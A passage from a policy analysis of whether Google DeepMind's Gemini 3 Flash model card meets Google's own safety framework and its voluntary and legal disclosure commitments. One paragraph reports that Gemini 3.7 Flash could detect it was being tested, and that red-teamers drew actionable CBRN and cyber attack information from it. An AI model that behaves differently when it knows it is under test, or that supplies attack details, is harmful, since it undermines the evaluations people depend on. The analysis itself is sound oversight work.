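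The newer argument still depends on assessments that Google has not published, and some public benchmark results seem to conflict with it. In the comparison that Google DeepMind published in July, Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark. It scored 49% to 3.1 Pro's 12% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, and 63.9% to 42.6% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering. Machine learning research is one of the framework's domains. Google may have had internal results showing that the MLE-Bench gain did not carry over to real research, but anyone reading only the card has to take "no material increase" on trust.

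Google DeepMind used the same sentence for 3.5 Flash-Lite, although the older claim would have been closer to the truth for that model. Flash-Lite scored 54.0% to 3.1 Pro's 73.8% on a test of coding in a terminal, and it also scored lower on machine learning engineering. It matched 3.1 Pro at 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Google ran extra cyber tests for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash but reports none for Flash-Lite, perhaps because of the gap in terminal coding.

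Gemini 3.7 Flash is the most informative case because Google tested it in every domain. Google DeepMind found that it reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Pro had, and also for CBRN, which 3.1 Pro had not reached in February. Some red-teaming experts got accurate, actionable information from it at every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind still placed it below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. It also had better situational awareness than 3.1 Pro. It could detect that it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions.

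A month earlier, Google had cleared 3.6 Flash in CBRN based on 3.1 Pro's results. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the two are not far apart in biology. On LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, 3.7 Flash scored 82.1% and 3.6 Flash scored 76.1%. Google reports no CBRN tests of 3.6 Flash that would show whether it reached the alert threshold.

The later results are reassuring about Gemini 3 Flash. Google built 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash and 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, so 3.7 Flash descends directly from 3 Flash. If that much stronger model reached no CCL in August 2026, 3 Flash very probably reached none in December 2025. This is better evidence than the comparison with Pro because it comes from tests of the Flash line. But it is still Google's own judgement, made under a revised framework, and Google did not have these results when it released 3 Flash.

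In September, Google again relied on another model's results, this time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind says 3.8 Flash outperforms 3.7 Flash on benchmarks for financial and legal agents, which have little to do with severe risks. But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold in two domains, and Google reports no extra tests of 3.8 Flash in either domain. In May and July, Google said it ran extra cyber tests on a new Flash model because earlier models had reached an alert threshold.

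## Whether the card meets Google's disclosure commitments

The Flash card probably complies with the letter of Google's commitments, mainly because they cover few models or require little. The strongest case against the card rests on the commitments Google made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which probably cover Flash. Google promised there to explain publicly how it assesses risk, but it published its conclusion about Flash without the comparison it was based on.

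Five voluntary commitments bear on the card:

| Commitment | Does it cover Flash? | Does the card satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Probably not | Nothing due if Flash is out of scope |
| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) | Probably | Largely, by pointing to the Pro card |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Probably | In part |
| Google's statement to *Fortune* (April 2025) | Yes | Yes |
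| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes, as Google applies it | Probably, if Flash is a version of Pro; doubtful if it is a new frontier model |

### Google's own framework

Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework has one rule for a new frontier model and another for later versions of it, but Google DeepMind defines neither term.

There are good reasons to call Flash a new model. Google gave it its own name, price and model card, and offered it alongside Pro. The rule for later versions seems designed for successive updates, since it stops applying once Google deploys a more capable model. Google also advertised Flash to developers as "frontier intelligence". If Flash was new, it needed early warning evaluations of its own, and the card reports none.

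In the card, Google DeepMind calls Flash "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which favours the other reading. A later version needs a new assessment only after a material gain. The framework sets no figure for "material", so Google decides whether Flash's two-point lead in coding counts.

Google applied the framework's risk acceptance criteria to Flash, which would have been unnecessary if the framework did not cover Flash. This weakens another argument Google could make, that Flash is not a frontier model and the framework therefore requires nothing for it.

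Even if Flash was a new model, Google has a defence, because version 3.0 of its framework lets it skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate" and does not require the earlier assessment to be of the same model. This defence is weaker than the more natural one, that Flash is a version of Pro, because the skipped step would be the early warning evaluations, which Google describes as central to its testing. Google therefore probably followed its framework on testing, provided that its unpublished comparison showed no material gain. It has since made such comparisons a formal step. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 framework calls them "material capability change assessments".

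Version 3.0 of the framework requires very little disclosure. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities, and it "may also consider" telling other organisations. It does not promise to publish test results for any model, so even the card's short paragraph on severe risks goes further than the framework requires.

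### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to publish a report for every significant new public release "within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible. It should also describe the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

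To be in scope, a model must be "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means the frontier on the day of a release, Flash was out of scope, since Epoch AI ranked it fourth at launch and Google already sold a stronger model. If it means the frontier of July 2023, Flash was in scope, along with many other models released since.

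The first reading fits the purpose of the commitments better. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), a post for the research organisation GovAI, describes the announcement as explicitly targeting frontier models. A threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover models far behind the frontier.

If the fixed threshold applied, Google would find the testing promise harder to keep than the reporting promise. The reporting promise covers only evaluations a company has conducted, so Google could keep it by publishing the results of whatever evaluations it ran. But the companies also promised internal and external red-teaming of models in scope, including for biological and cyber risks. The human red-teaming results in the Flash card don't mention either risk.

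### The G7 and Seoul commitments

Google's international commitments cover more models. In October 2023 it agreed to a G7 code of conduct. In the *Fortune* article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote its promise to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of "advanced AI systems". That phrase isn't limited to systems that lead the industry. Google reports Flash's capabilities directly and refers readers to the Pro card for limitations and acceptable use. That is enough if Flash has the same limitations as Pro, which Google implies but does not show.

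*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Flash nearly matched Pro overall, so it probably qualifies, although a strict reader could say that fourth place does not match the best. The signatories also affirm much the same practices as those in the White House text, including red-teaming for severe threats and public reporting of capabilities and limitations. The Seoul commitments can therefore cover a model that falls outside the scope of the White House text.

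In the first Seoul commitment, companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. An assessment doesn't have to include testing, and the commitment mentions evaluation results only "as appropriate". Google assessed Flash and summarises the assessment in the card. But under the commitment, an assessment should also consider the context of deployment and how well the safeguards work, and Google's published argument covers only capability. It leaves out Flash's low price, its use as the default model in the Gemini app, and how well Pro's safeguards work on Flash. Companies also agreed to monitor how close a model is to their risk thresholds, but Google gives no estimate of this for Flash.

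In the seventh commitment, companies promise public transparency about all of this, except for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Neither exception easily covers Google's basis for calling Flash "less capable". Google published many of Flash's benchmark scores at launch, and naming the measure it used would not have helped an attacker. Google disclosed that it had relied on Pro's results, explained why, and linked to them. Readers can follow that argument but can't check the claim that Flash is less capable, so Google kept this commitment only in part.

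Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google mentions no outside testing for severe risks in the Flash card. The Pro report describes testing by unnamed outsiders, but that satisfies the commitment for Flash only if Pro's assessment also counts as Flash's.

### One full report per model family

In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company would release a more complete safety report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google did so for Gemini 3. It published the FSF report in November 2025, the month it released Pro, and Google DeepMind presented the Pro card as a source of information about the whole "Gemini 3 family of models".

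This standard is easy to meet, because Google decides how long a model family lasts. In September 2026, ten months after the Pro report, Google DeepMind still described Gemini 3.8 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 series. By then Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the CBRN alert threshold, which Pro had not, and a single report from November 2025 could not have included that result.

Google has published more than it promised. It gave results in every domain for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, though in model cards rather than separate full reports. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations", and in late July 2026 the page listed one, for Gemini 3 Pro.

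Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, objected to the policy when Google announced it. He feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which are models trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. Kahn and Nolan report that he warned such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

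Bankston wrote eight months before Flash came out, and Google has not said whether Flash is a fine-tuned version of Pro. His point still matters for any model derived from another, especially for its behaviour and safeguards. Google addressed only part of it by testing Flash for content safety and child safety.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Bankston's objection was part of a wider dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics accused the company of breaking its White House and Seoul commitments, but Google called the accusation "inaccurate" and said it had tested the model before release.

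Most of that criticism does not apply to Flash. Bankston called the 2.5 Pro card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Google published the Flash card in the month of release, and the severe-risk results it relied on were already public.

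In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI makes the narrower charge that Google explicitly violated the Seoul commitment on outside involvement, because it would not say whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google improved on this with Gemini 3 Pro by announcing that the UK AI Security Institute had early access. The Flash card doesn't say whether any government tested Flash.

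OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4.1 than Google later did about Gemini 3 Flash. In April 2025 it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that had tested below OpenAI's risk thresholds. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold. Google at least published a card for Flash and compared Flash with a tested model of similar strength.

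### The European code of practice

European regulators accept that a developer can sometimes reuse an earlier assessment. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

At a minimum, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They identify the possible large-scale risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not. The analysis includes evaluations of the model. But signatories need not repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate". Google uses very similar wording in version 3.0 of its framework.

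Taken literally, "the model's previous" assessments are assessments of the same model, so Google could reuse Pro's results only if Flash counts as a version of Pro. A looser recital earlier in the chapter says that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the risks "stemming from the model", which could include an assessment of a closely related model.

The code also exempts developers from some of its provisions when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than another. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of such a model need not publish summaries of its frameworks and model reports, which the code otherwise expects where they are needed to reduce risk. An encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the developer is exempt from independent outside evaluation if it can show the model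 is similarly safe to one already shown to comply. That judgement depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks.

Google could reasonably claim this status for Flash, because its scores are close to Pro's on most tests. The main difficulty is that Flash outscores Pro in agentic coding, which is relevant to cyber risk. Google would also have to demonstrate the similarity, and the words "less capable" aren't evidence of it. It might provide that evidence privately, since signatories report their measures to the EU's AI Office. Google doesn't mention the code or claim the status in the card, so the card doesn't show whether Google met the conditions.

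### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, did not apply to the release of Flash. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and Google had released Flash 15 days earlier. If the law had applied, it would have avoided most of the argument over whether Flash was new. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the trigger as deploying "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so a substantial modification is enough, whether or not the model has become more capable.

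Under the law, a large developer must assess catastrophic risks and publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys such a model, as the National Law Review explains. Catastrophic risks include a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other compliance measures, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Developers may redact trade secrets. The Flash card covers the assessment in a paragraph and refers to Pro for the results, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators.

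SB 53 might not have required Google to run new tests on Flash, because developers assess models under their own frameworks, and the law may allow a company to rely on a related model if its framework does. But SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. The difference between a "new frontier AI model" and a "subsequent version", which Google left undefined, could therefore have legal consequences for later releases. Google has continued to rely on related models since the law took effect, beginning with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026.

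### The case for relying on Pro

The best argument for Google's approach is that thorough testing takes up specialists' time. Repeating everything Google did for Pro, from expert red-teaming to the persuasion study, on a slightly weaker model would take specialists away from stronger models, where they are more likely to find something dangerous. Under the EU code, scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk, which supports this reasoning. Google was also open about what it did, since readers can see from the card that the severe-risk results come from tests of Pro.

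This is a good argument against repeating every test, but it does not justify reporting none. The European Commission distinguishes the full assessment from "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, which signatories run at set points in a model's life. Google later took a middle course by running extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and it could have done the same for 3 Flash. It could also have explained in one sentence, without new tests, what "less capable" was based on.
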